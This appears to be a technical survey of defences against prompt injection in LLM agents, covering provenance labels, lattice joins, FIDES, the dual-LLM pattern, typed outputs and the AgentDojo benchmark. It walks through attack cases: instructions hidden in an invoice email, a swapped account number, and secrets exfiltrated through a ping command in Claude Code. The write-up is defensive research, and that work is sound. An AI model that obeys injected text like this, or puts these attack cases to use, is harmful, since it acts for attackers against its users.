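# Fine-grained data-flow tracking and control-data separation in LLM agents

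## Why agents confuse instructions with data, and how labels record where data came from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a piece of text. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model a list of tools, which are software functions such as "read my email" or "make a bank transfer", and runs the ones the model picks. Agents act with their users' accounts and permissions, but much of the text they read comes from strangers. Someone can place text in data the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model may treat that text as an instruction and make the agent act for whoever wrote it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

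One family of defences changes the program around the model but not the model itself. These designs separate an agent's control flow (which tools it calls, in what order and under what conditions) from its data flow (the path of each value from where the agent reads it to where the agent uses it). They also record where each value came from, so that ordinary code can block an unsafe action regardless of the model's output. The underlying theory dates from computer security research of the 1970s.

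### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools and their parameters. The model returns either an answer in prose or a structured request for a tool call, with the function's name and arguments. If it requests a call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers in prose.

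Each message in the history has a role. "System" marks the developer's standing instructions, "user" the request, "assistant" the model's output, and "tool" what a tool returned. But before every query the program flattens the conversation into a single string, in which the roles are just more text. A developer can train a model to give less weight to text marked as a tool result, but nothing guarantees that it will. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that LLMs have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) add in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that every input token can contribute to the output, so anything in the history may affect the next action. Measuring how much a piece of text affected an action usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not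 give.

Older systems also confused instructions with data, and they solved the problem in a lower layer. Processors can mark regions of memory as data and refuse to execute them (the "no-execute" bit), and databases accept prepared statements, which never run input such as a customer's name as a command. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws this comparison and finds no equivalent layer inside an LLM. Developers have tried wrapping untrusted text in special delimiters and running detectors over it, but persistent attackers have got past both. The paper also conjectures that attackers will always evade defences that depend on the model itself. Nobody has proved this, but a bank, for example, probably should not rely on such defences.

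Perfect separation would also prevent an agent from following instructions it finds, which people sometimes want it to do, for instance with the steps in an installation guide. So the program needs a reliable way to decide when following such instructions is safe, which requires identifying whose instructions they are.

### One request, two attacks

Suppose a user types, "Pay the invoice Acme emailed me and post a summary to my manager." The agent has to find the email, extract the amount and account number, call a payment tool, write a summary and post it to the manager's chat.

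An attacker who can get text into that email has two options. The first is to hide an instruction in it, such as a line in white type telling the assistant to forward the user's latest contract to an outside address before paying. If the model treats the line as part of its task, the agent makes a tool call that the user never asked for. This is an attack on control flow. It is also an *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker plants text where the agent will fetch it instead of talking to the agent.

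The second option needs no instruction. The email looks like a normal invoice, but with the attacker's account number in place of Acme's. The agent calls the right tools in the right order but pays the attacker, which makes this an attack on data flow. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), whose running example also uses a poisoned Acme invoice, points out that a plan can follow the user's intentions exactly and still send the transfer to a bank account the attacker chose. Kim and colleagues call this kind of attack data injection and liken it to "data-only" attacks on conventional software, in which an intruder runs no code but feeds bad values to a legitimate program. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists malicious data separately from malicious instructions.

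The difference matters for defence because a model that had learned to ignore every command in an email would stop the first attack but still send the money to the second attacker, as an accounts clerk might.

Some cases fall between instructions and data. A user may ask the agent to look up how to install a program and follow the guide it finds. If the search tool returns a guide from a fake repository, the agent will run the attacker's script because the user told it to follow the guide.

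A simple precaution is to have the model choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data, and then to withhold the rest. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. But in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The invoice example is one such case, because the agent needs the payment tool to do its job. The program still has to control which value goes into the tool's account field, and for that it needs a record of where the value came from.

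### Sources, sinks and labels

A *source* is a place where data enters the system, such as the inbox, a web page, a company database or the user's own message. A *sink* is a point where data has an effect or leaves the system. The invoice task has two obvious sinks, the account field of the payment tool and the message posted to the manager. Other sinks are easier to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which text hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and place them in a `ping` command. The network lookup by `ping` carried the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which was listed as harmless.

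Between source and sink, the program attaches a *label* to the data. The label records the data's *integrity*, which is how far it can be trusted given who could have written it, and its *confidentiality*, which is who may read it. In the coarsest version, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or secret. The program would then label results from a public web search as untrusted and public, and results from a well-kept corporate database as trusted and secret.

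Agents constantly combine data, so there has to be a rule for the label of the result. The rule is the *join*: a derived value is as restricted as all its inputs together. Costa and colleagues illustrate it with sets of people. Let A, B and C have permission to read one document, and B, C and D another. A text that draws on both is readable by

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A drops out because A had no right to see the second document, and D because D had no right to see the first. For integrity the sets list possible writers, and there the program takes the union. If A, B and C could have written to one document and B, C and D to the other, then

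{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D},

and any of the four may have shaped the combined text. Readers can only disappear as data mixes, and suspects can only accumulate. With the two-valued labels the same rule makes anything derived from a secret a secret, and anything derived from untrusted text untrusted.

Labels with an ordering and a join of this sort form a *lattice*, a structure in which any two elements have a least upper bound, meaning the mildest label that is at least as restrictive as both. (Strictly, a lattice also has greatest lower bounds, which this use of labels does not need.) For a label with two parts the program joins each part separately. Girrens and Wang write the rule as

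(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂),

with *c* for confidentiality and *i* for integrity. The second symbol points downwards because they put "trusted" at the top of the integrity scale, where Costa and colleagues put it at the bottom. The results are the same.

This approach builds on three earlier works. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out the confidentiality rule that sensitive data must not reach a destination that lacks the authority to receive it. Dorothy Denning's "A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow" (1976) gave every value a security class and let information move only where the ordering of the classes allowed it. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report added the integrity rule that low-integrity data must not influence an action that requires high integrity.

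A *policy* is a rule about which labels a tool call or its arguments may carry. Code checks the rule just before the call takes effect. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a tool call with consequences only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that sends information out only if everyone who can read the receiving channel is allowed to read that information.

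In the invoice example, both rules can block actions the user wants. The account number came from an email written by an outsider, so it is untrusted and the first rule blocks the payment. This stops a payment to a false account number, but it also stops a payment to the real one, because a label records who could have written a value, not whether the value is correct. Paying Acme requires deliberately raising the number's integrity, for example through code that compares it with the account Acme used last year, or through the user's confirmation. This is called *endorsement*. The summary raises a similar problem with confidentiality. If only an email's sender and recipients are permitted to read it, the manager is excluded, and a strict reading of the second rule forbids a post that the user explicitly requested. Deliberately lowering a value's confidentiality is called *declassification*.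 Much of the practical difficulty of these systems lies in deciding when to allow endorsement or declassification.

A label summarizes a value's *provenance*, the record of the sources it came from or was derived from. Some systems keep the full record. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) store the messages, tool calls and tool results of a run as a graph in which each event points to the earlier events it may depend on. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and a parallel rule tracks secrets. Their example policy blocks any message to an outside recipient that is both tainted and secret. In the run they describe, an agent reads a vendor's document containing an injected instruction, opens an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The graph connects that email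 to both the document and the file, so the policy blocks it.

Because labels record what a value may depend on, a system can mark a value as untrusted even when no untrusted text affected it, which is known as over-tainting. The system can also miss information that travels without being copied, as when an observer learns something from which action the agent took.

### What the attacker controls

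These guarantees hold only under a stated threat model. The usual model assumes that the user's request, the agent's configuration and the policies are trustworthy, and that data tools bring back from outside is not. Costa and colleagues assume that the adversary can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of certain tool calls, but cannot directly see the model's queries and responses. The usual model does not cover badly written policies or users who attack their own agents. Palumbo and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the policy permits. Timing and other side channels are usually excluded as well.

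Researchers disagree about whether to trust two items. One is the description of each tool, which the program also gives to the model. Costa and colleagues trust it, while Girrens and Wang allow for a third-party tool whose name and description are an attack and whose code may do anything when the agent calls it.

Costa and colleagues count the model among the trusted parts, while *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs. The difference is smaller than it looks, because in both cases code outside the model checks every call the model proposes. It still matters when the model makes a mistake that no outside input caused. If the model gets the user's request wrong and picks the wrong payee from the user's own trusted address book, all the data involved is correctly labeled as trusted, so a rule that checks only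 integrity labels will allow the payment.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the measurements in this field come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four working environments, called suites, filled with invented emails, files, messages and bank records. A *user task* is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill stored in a file or booking a hotel. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a particular account or emailing out a security code. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite and plants the attacker's text where the agent will come across it.

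The first version had 629 such pairings. Version 1.2.2, which Girrens and Wang use, has 949. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports the same total for version 1.2.1. All the added pairings are in Workspace, where the number of injection tasks rose from 6 to 14. The US AI Safety Institute's *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark, added Workspace tasks in which the attacker tries to steal data in bulk.

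| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | Chat messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Transfers, statements, account details | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Evaluations of these defences often use an attack called "tool knowledge". The attacker plants text presented as an important message that the agent must deal with first. The text lists the tools to call, in order, to reach the attacker's goal. This assumes the attacker already knows the agent's tools, which is a fair assumption for any widely sold product.

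*Utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes correctly, measured both with and without an attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Fixed code computes both, mostly by inspecting the state of the simulated environment after the run, because the same injection might also manipulate an LLM judge.

Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a port of the benchmark to another testing framework, quotes two results from the public leaderboard for models without added defences. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks when not under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 48% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, completed 89% of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 7% of the time. Both models are now old. The improvement is real, but the attack was a generic public one, and the American and British AI safety institutes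 have since developed better attacks that they have not published.

AgentDojo has known faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a case in which the planted text overwrites the bill the user wanted to pay, so no agent, however secure, could finish the task. Costa and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand and found that AgentDojo had counted some as successful even though a policy had blocked the tool call.

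A more basic limit is that the benchmark's injection tasks are all instructions to the agent, so they mostly test the first of the two attacks on the invoice. An agent could have an attack success rate of zero and still send money to a false account number that arrived with no instruction attached. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem in 2024. They wrote that isolating the planner from untrusted text would not help a user who asks for a hotel recommendation if one listing is written to make sure the agent always recommends it.

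## Coarse labelling: one label for the whole conversation

The simplest way to use labels in an agent is to keep one label for the whole conversation. This *context label* is the join of the labels of everything the planner has read so far. The planner is the model and the surrounding code that together choose tool calls. Every later action and argument gets the context label. The method is older than LLM agents. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes LIO, a Haskell library that attaches one "current" label to a computation and everything in its scope, and raises that label when the program reads something secret. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub Copilot CLI, a terminal-based coding agent, keeps a context label when the user turns on an experimental setting.

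### How the program computes the context label

Costa and colleagues set out the method in two short algorithms, one for the agent loop and one for what they call the basic planner. Together they work like this:

1. The conversation starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. Both normally carry the least restrictive label, trusted and public, so the context label starts there too.
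2. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the planner appends it to the history and replaces the context label C with C ⊔ ℓ.
3. The loop sends the history to the model. The response gets the label of the history joined with the label of the tool list. The tool list is trusted and public, so the result is just C.
4. If the response requests a call to a tool *f* with arguments a₁, …, aₙ, the choice of *f* and every argument get the label C.
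5. Code checks the call against the policy and makes the call only if it passes.
6. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. The loop then goes back to step 2.

The loop also puts the label from step 6 on any stored data the tool may have changed. If the agent saves text from a stranger's email to a file, the file is labelled untrusted, and the text is still untrusted when the agent reads it back.

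Labelling is *sound* if no value ever gets a milder label than the data that affected it. Step 3 ensures this by treating every part of the model's input as having affected the response, because the loop cannot reliably determine which parts did. Even if an attacker fools the model completely and dictates every word of the response, the attacker cannot change its label.

The price is over-tainting. Most of what an agent reads has no effect on most of what it does, and the context label counts it anyway. (Some researchers try to narrow the label by estimating which inputs mattered, as in *Sightline* (2026), but an estimate can miss a real influence.)

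### The two standard policies

The policy check in step 5 usually combines the two basic rules from the previous section, which the labels in these steps make exact. The first covers *consequential* calls, such as payments or deletions. If ℓ_f is the label of the tool choice and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments, the call may go ahead only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, _),

where T means trusted and the underscore stands for any confidentiality. One untrusted argument is enough to block the call.

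The second rule covers calls that send data out. Suppose an argument *a* goes into a channel whose readers are the set R, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. The call may go ahead only if

ℓ_a = (_, S) with S ⊑ R,

where S is the set of people permitted to read the argument. Smaller reader sets are more restrictive, so S ⊑ R means that R is contained in S.

The confidentiality rule only limits who can receive information, so it does not stop prompt injection by itself. An injected instruction could still make the agent send a silly or misleading message to someone entitled to read the data in it. The integrity rule by itself lets an agent send secrets anywhere as long as nothing untrusted has entered the context. That can be reasonable, since the user may well have wanted to share them and an outsider's text cannot have prompted the disclosure, a property security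 researchers call *robust declassification*.

A developer therefore has to choose a combination for each tool. In AgentDojo experiments, Costa and colleagues required a trusted context for transferring money, changing a password or booking a hotel. Sending an email or chat message had to satisfy at least one of the two rules, and adding participants to a calendar event had to satisfy both. They also tightened the confidentiality rule to reject outgoing messages containing an untrusted link, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

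Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel uses the "either" version with an added approval step. The code allows the post if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and checks whether they are all permitted to read the message. If any are not, it shows the user an approval request identifying the people who would gain access.

The basic algorithm adds the labels of what a tool reads only after the policy check, which is too late for tools that read and send data in one call. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. The agent has not read the ledger before the call, so the context label does not yet reflect its confidentiality. The check passes, and the email is sent before the label changes. In their system, each tool declares in advance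 what it will read, and the system checks the call against the label the context would have afterwards. It then checks the actual result before adding it to the history, in case the declaration was wrong.

### The invoice under one label

The earlier request was to pay Acme's invoice and post a summary to the manager. Suppose only the user and Acme may read the email, and the policy requires the post to satisfy both rules.

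| Step | Label of the call | Decision | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | (none) | (none) | trusted; anyone may read |
| Read Acme's email | trusted; anyone may read | allowed | untrusted; user and Acme |
| Pay the invoice | untrusted; user and Acme | refused | unchanged |
| Post summary to manager | untrusted; user and Acme | refused | unchanged |

(In the written algorithm a refusal ends the run. In the experiments the planner instead received a message saying that the policy had blocked the call, and could carry on.)

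The post to the manager fails both the confidentiality rule and the integrity rule. Finer tracking would not fix the confidentiality failure, because the manager would still have no recorded permission to read the email. The integrity failure is partly over-tainting. The user named the manager and asked for the post, so neither the choice of tool nor the recipient needed to depend on the email. But the model wrote the recipient's name into the call after reading the email, and with only one label the program cannot tell whether the name came from the user's request or from an attacker.

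The program would refuse the payment once the agent had opened the email, even if the user had typed Acme's account number and the amount into the request. It would allow the same payment if the agent paid first and read the email afterwards. An unnecessary read can therefore prevent the agent from completing a task. Costa and colleagues describe a Slack task in which the user had already specified the channel, but the planner still fetched the list of channels, which lowered the integrity of its context.

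Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a call fails because the context is too untrusted or its reader set is too small, no sequence of further reads will unblock it. If the agent looks up Acme in the company's register of suppliers, it may learn that the account number is correct, but the context label does not change. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of labels in its Agent Framework, lists this as a known limitation: after one untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report.

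Over-tainting also affects confidentiality. Microsoft describes an agent answering the inbox of a user called Alex. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another, from Marco, asks about them, although Marco is not authorised to see them yet. After the agent has read both, the reader set is

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the agent cannot reply to Marco without approval. This prevents a real leak, and one that needs no attacker. But the same label would also hold back a reply that told Marco only that Alex was on holiday.

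Security researchers call the gradual spread of restrictive labels *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of five agents working on tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, with one call in each task marked as sensitive. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, and compared it with the share in an ideal layout, where agents that needed each other's results had direct links. In layouts missing some of those links, the gap grew as tasks got longer. Using more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. The simulation used no language model and counted restricted calls, many of which a real policy might allow, so it is better evidence of how labels spread than of how many tasks would fail.

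In the worst case, every piece of data ends up with every label, so a policy can no longer use the labels to tell data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses this as "label explosion".

### Three kinds of granularity

A tracking system can be fine-grained in one respect and coarse in another, because granularity involves at least three settings, though people often describe it as if it were only one.

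| Design choice | Coarse version | Finer version |
|---|---|---|
| What carries a label | The whole conversation | Each message, variable or field |
| How much detail a label holds | Two levels, such as trusted and untrusted | Sets of sources, writers or readers |
| What the policy checks | The call as a whole | Each argument separately |

The labels in the inbox example are detailed, since each one lists individual people, but the whole context has only one label. More detail helps when it shows that a flow is harmless. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out. A two-level label would have recorded only that the context was secret. But even a detailed label cannot show which email a sentence came from.

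Checking arguments separately is useless if they all carry the same label, as they do under the basic planner. Microsoft's format for tool calls allows an argument to have a different label from the call itself. In one sample request to post a chat message, the call is labelled untrusted, but the message text is labelled trusted and has its own list of permitted readers. A policy can use this difference only if the agent has kept the text separate from untrusted material.

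The same limit applies to labels at the source. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its tools puts a single label on each result, even when a search returns issues from many repositories. If one repository is private, the whole result is labelled private. *Package ifc* on pkg.go.dev explains that the items arrive in one block and, once in the agent's context, can be copied anywhere together. Separate labels would help only if the enforcement code could send individual items to different places. Until then, someone might see a "public" label and release an item that had arrived alongside private data. So labelling every field gains little if the program then pastes all the fields into the model's history.

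Deciding which parts of the context need separate labels is still an open problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web-browsing agent could label text by the site it came from. This would follow a boundary that browsers already enforce, though a single page can contain text from many writers.

### When one label is enough

Many agents never need finer labels than this. If an agent has no privileged tools, the worst outcome is a wrong answer, and Microsoft advises skipping labels altogether. The same advice applies when all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted destination.

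Read-only work is also mostly safe under a context label. Microsoft proposes always allowing tools that only read and have no contact with the outside world. A tool that reads from the open web sends information out in its search queries, so the proposed rule allows it only when all its arguments are public. Tools that can destroy data may always need the user's approval.

One label also works when the sinks accept the kind of data the agent has read. A coding agent that works only on public repositories has no secrets to leak, and one that reads only the code in private repositories sees nothing that GitHub's server marks as untrusted. (The server marks issue text as untrusted even in private repositories.) Problems arise when an agent combines untrusted text, private data and a public channel. Costa and colleagues found that policy checks blocked most of the basic planner's banking tasks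 but almost none of its travel tasks. Many travel tasks used tools that the policy allowed in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data escaped.

Within these limits, coarse labelling can stop attacks. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports, and an attacker hides an instruction in one of them to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. Even if the model obeys, reading the file labels the context private, so the comment tool, which accepts only public data, blocks the post. The agent can still summarise and classify the report. Coarse labelling is harder to use with an agent that must read an outsider's email and then make a payment, because the email makes the whole context untrusted.

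Coarse systems are also easier to build. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (Vassena, Russo and colleagues, 2022) compares two small programming languages, one that labels every value and one that labels the running computation. The coarse language needed fewer annotations from programmers, and the security proofs for the fine-grained language were 43% to 74% longer.

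Vassena and colleagues' main result is a proof that programs in either language can be translated into the other without losing precision, although researchers had long assumed that coarse tracking was inherently less precise. The coarse language needs one extra feature, a way to limit the scope of a label. A program can then read a secret inside a closed block and return to its earlier label when the block ends, while the result stays protected by its own label. The proof concerns ordinary programs, not language models, but the basic planner lacks a comparable feature. Everything the planner reads stays in the history for every later query, so it has no way to handle an email without also reading it.

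## Passing untrusted values by reference and reading them with an isolated model

An agent can forward an email without reading it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed an assistant that treats all untrusted text this way. It has two language models and ordinary software called the controller. The *privileged* model plans how to carry out the user's request and chooses tool calls, but it never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and returns a result, but it has no tools. The controller runs the tools and passes values between the models.

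If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together like this:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so without showing the planner the text.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
4. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
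5. The controller stores the reply as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
6. The planner writes a reply to the user containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary before displaying it.

A name like `$VAR1` is a *variable reference*. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only a model that cannot call tools. The planner also receives the summary only as a variable reference, because an injection can make the quarantined model repeat the attacker's text. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that the answer is one of them before showing it to the planner.

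Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and more awkward to use than an ordinary assistant, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner undoes the protection. An attacker could also trick the user into leaking private data by making a hijacked quarantined model output the data encoded as a meaningless-looking string, with instructions to paste it into a stranger's website.

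### How FIDES hides and restores values

Costa and colleagues combined this pattern with labels in a planner called FIDES. A simpler design, which they call a variable passing planner, replaces every tool result with a variable. FIDES replaces only the parts that would raise the context label, so the planner can still safely read the rest.

This works because tools usually return structured data, such as a list of emails that each have a sender, a subject and a body. A tool can label the whole result, each field, or any level in between, and a label on one part covers everything inside it. When a result arrives, a function called HIDE works through it from the top:

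1. It compares the label ℓ of the current part with the context label C.
2. If ℓ ⋢ C, adding this part to the history would raise the context label. HIDE stores the part in the planner's memory with its label and puts a new variable name in the history.
3. If ℓ ⊑ C and the part is a list or an object with fields, HIDE repeats the check on each item or field.
4. If ℓ ⊑ C and the part is a simple value, HIDE leaves it visible.

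Every visible value then has a label at or below C, so C ⊔ ℓ = C and the context label does not change.

When the model requests a tool call, a second function, EXPAND, replaces each variable name in the arguments with the stored value and its original label. The basic planner from the previous section gives the tool choice and all the arguments one label ℓ. FIDES can produce a call of the form

f^ℓ (a₁^ℓ₁, a₂^ℓ₂, …),

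in which each argument has its own label. A policy for `send_message` can then require a trusted tool choice and a trusted recipient, but allow a message body that draws on an untrusted web search.

The variable names give the planner some information about what they stand for. For example, `#read_emails_0.subject` includes the tool, a sequence number and the field. The planner has two extra tools. `inspect` puts a variable's content into the history and raises the context label to match. `query_llm` sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model, then stores the answer in a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables in the query, so untrusted text does not become trusted by passing through the quarantined model.

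### The invoice with variables

In the invoice example, suppose the mail tool labels the sender's address and the date as trusted and public. It labels the subject and body as untrusted and readable only by the user and Acme. FIDES could handle the request with these calls:

```
1. read_emails(sender="Acme", number=1)
2. query_llm(prompt="Find the account number", input=#read_emails_0.body)
3. query_llm(prompt="Find the amount due", input=#read_emails_0.body)
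4. send_money(recipient=#query_llm_0, amount=#query_llm_1)
5. query_llm(prompt="Summarise this invoice", input=#read_emails_0.body)
6. send_message(recipient="manager", message=#query_llm_2)
```

The planner never sees the body of the email, so a line in white type telling it to forward a contract has no effect on which tools it calls. The context label stays trusted and public throughout. After EXPAND, the policy check sees these labels:

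| Part of the call | Label |
|---|---|
| Choice of `send_money` | trusted; anyone may read |
| Account number and amount | untrusted; user and Acme |
| Choice of `send_message`, and its recipient | trusted; anyone may read |
| Message text | untrusted; user and Acme |

With one label for the whole conversation, both calls failed the integrity rule. Here, the message passes any integrity rule that checks the tool choice and the recipient but not the text. The manager still has no recorded permission to read the email, but Costa and colleagues' policy for messages accepts a call that satisfies either the integrity rule or the permission rule, so the trusted context is enough.

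Whether the payment goes through depends on how strict the policy is. A rule that requires every argument to be trusted still refuses it, because the account number came from the email. In the AgentDojo experiments, the rule for `send_money` checked the label of the tool choice but not the arguments. That rule would allow payment of Acme's real invoice, but also of a fake one with the attacker's account number. Hiding the email stops the injected instruction under either rule, but only the strict rule stops a payment to the false account number.

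If the user had typed the account number and amount into the request, both arguments would be trusted. Even the strict rule would then allow the payment after the agent had opened the email, whereas it would block the payment if the whole context had a single label.

### Three kinds of task

Some tasks are impossible for a planner that sees only names. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the data says. Let ⟦t⟧d be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the stored data is d, leaving out queries to the model. If D is the set of all possible states of the data, the task is data-independent when

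⋂_{d ∈ D} ⟦t⟧d ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence works in every case. Otherwise the task is *data-dependent*. (For this definition to cover forwarding an email, a variable reference has to count as the same argument whatever it contains.)

The paper illustrates the taxonomy with three requests to an office assistant:

| Request | Kind of task | What the planner has to do |
|---|---|---|
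| Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack | Data-independent | Pass `#read_emails_0` to `send_message` |
| Summarise the top three emails and send the summary on Slack | Data-independent, with a quarantined query | Have the quarantined model write the summary, then pass `#query_llm_0` to `send_message` |
| Check the top three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event | Data-dependent | Find out what the emails say before choosing the next call |

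In the calendar task, the planner must either call `set_event` or stop. The quarantined model can determine whether an email contains a meeting request, but its answer goes into another variable that the planner cannot read. If the planner inspects the emails instead, it can choose between the two actions, but its context becomes untrusted and an injected instruction can reach the planner.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. About a quarter were data-independent without a quarantined query, half were data-independent only with one, and a fifth were data-dependent. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the Workspace suite but more than 40% of Banking and Slack, where users often ask the agent to follow instructions in a file or on a web page.

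Hidden values can still affect the planner indirectly, for example through the length of a list. In one Slack task, the user asked the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The variable-passing planner could not read the channel names or the messages, but it could see how many messages each channel returned. One channel returned an empty list, so the planner added Alice to that channel. This was correct, but anyone able to post in those channels could have changed the result by posting more messages.

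The planner may also guess instead of inspecting hidden values. In a banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the dates and amounts but hid the descriptions. GPT-4o decided that one large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the descriptions. The policy allowed the change because the context was still trusted.

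### Showing the planner a short answer

To complete the calendar task, the planner needs only a yes or a no. FIDES lets it specify the type of answer that `query_llm` may return, and *constrained decoding* enforces this by preventing the quarantined model from producing any text that does not fit. The task then takes up to five calls:

1. The planner fetches the three emails, whose text stays hidden in a variable.
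2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only a boolean as the answer.
3. It uses `inspect` to see that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model pick out the date, time and participants, which go into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to `set_event`.

The planner sees the yes-or-no answer in step 3, but the event details stay hidden. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry:

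bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A boolean is true or false, an enumeration is one item from a fixed list, and a string can be any text at all. FIDES then pairs each security label ℓ with a type μ and joins the two parts separately:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

An answer labelled ((untrusted, public), bool) is still untrusted, but a policy can endorse it in a limited way by allowing consequential calls after the planner has read it, while refusing them after the planner has read an untrusted string.

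The limit works because an attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can still only choose between true and false. The attacker cannot add a new instruction, so the planner follows one of two courses of action that the attacker did not write. An enumeration with n options gives the attacker n choices, or log₂ n bits of information. A string has no such limit and can contain a new task.

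Even one bit can do damage. If the planner asks whether an invoice looks genuine and pays when the answer is yes, the attacker needs to control only that bit. The labels also do not record how many answers the planner has seen. Since bool ⊔ bool = bool, a context has the same type label after twenty yes-or-no answers as after one, although twenty answers have more than a million possible combinations. A policy to limit the total would have to count the answers separately.

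Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when policy checks were on, but this result is not evidence about typed labels.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents that rely on restricted types. The planner can receive integers, decimal numbers, booleans and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.

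Their programming agent plans repairs with a model that never sees the bug report. A quarantined agent reads the report and returns the type of bug, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspect places in the code, each given as a file number and line numbers. The planning model uses this list to write three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the report chooses the best plan but returns only its number. Text injected into the report therefore never reaches the agent that edits the code.

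No injection succeeded against any of the three agents. But Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their threat model, so a false bug report could still send the agent to the wrong file, and fake reviews could raise a product's scores.

Numbers also need limits, since a long enough integer or list of integers can encode text. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a web agent that must also give a minimum and maximum for every number it requests. If a task needs free text, such as a contributor's full name, the agent can ask for it, but the user must approve or edit the answer before it reaches the planner.

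### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues' 2025 system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), uses the same separation but asks the user about risky flows. A trusted agent plans and sees untrusted data only as names such as `#DATA0`, while an untrusted agent reads the data. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the untrusted agent can have tools, such as web search or a shell cut off from the user's private files. An access token, the kind of credential online services use to limit what a program can do, sets this agent's permissions, and the default is no permissions.

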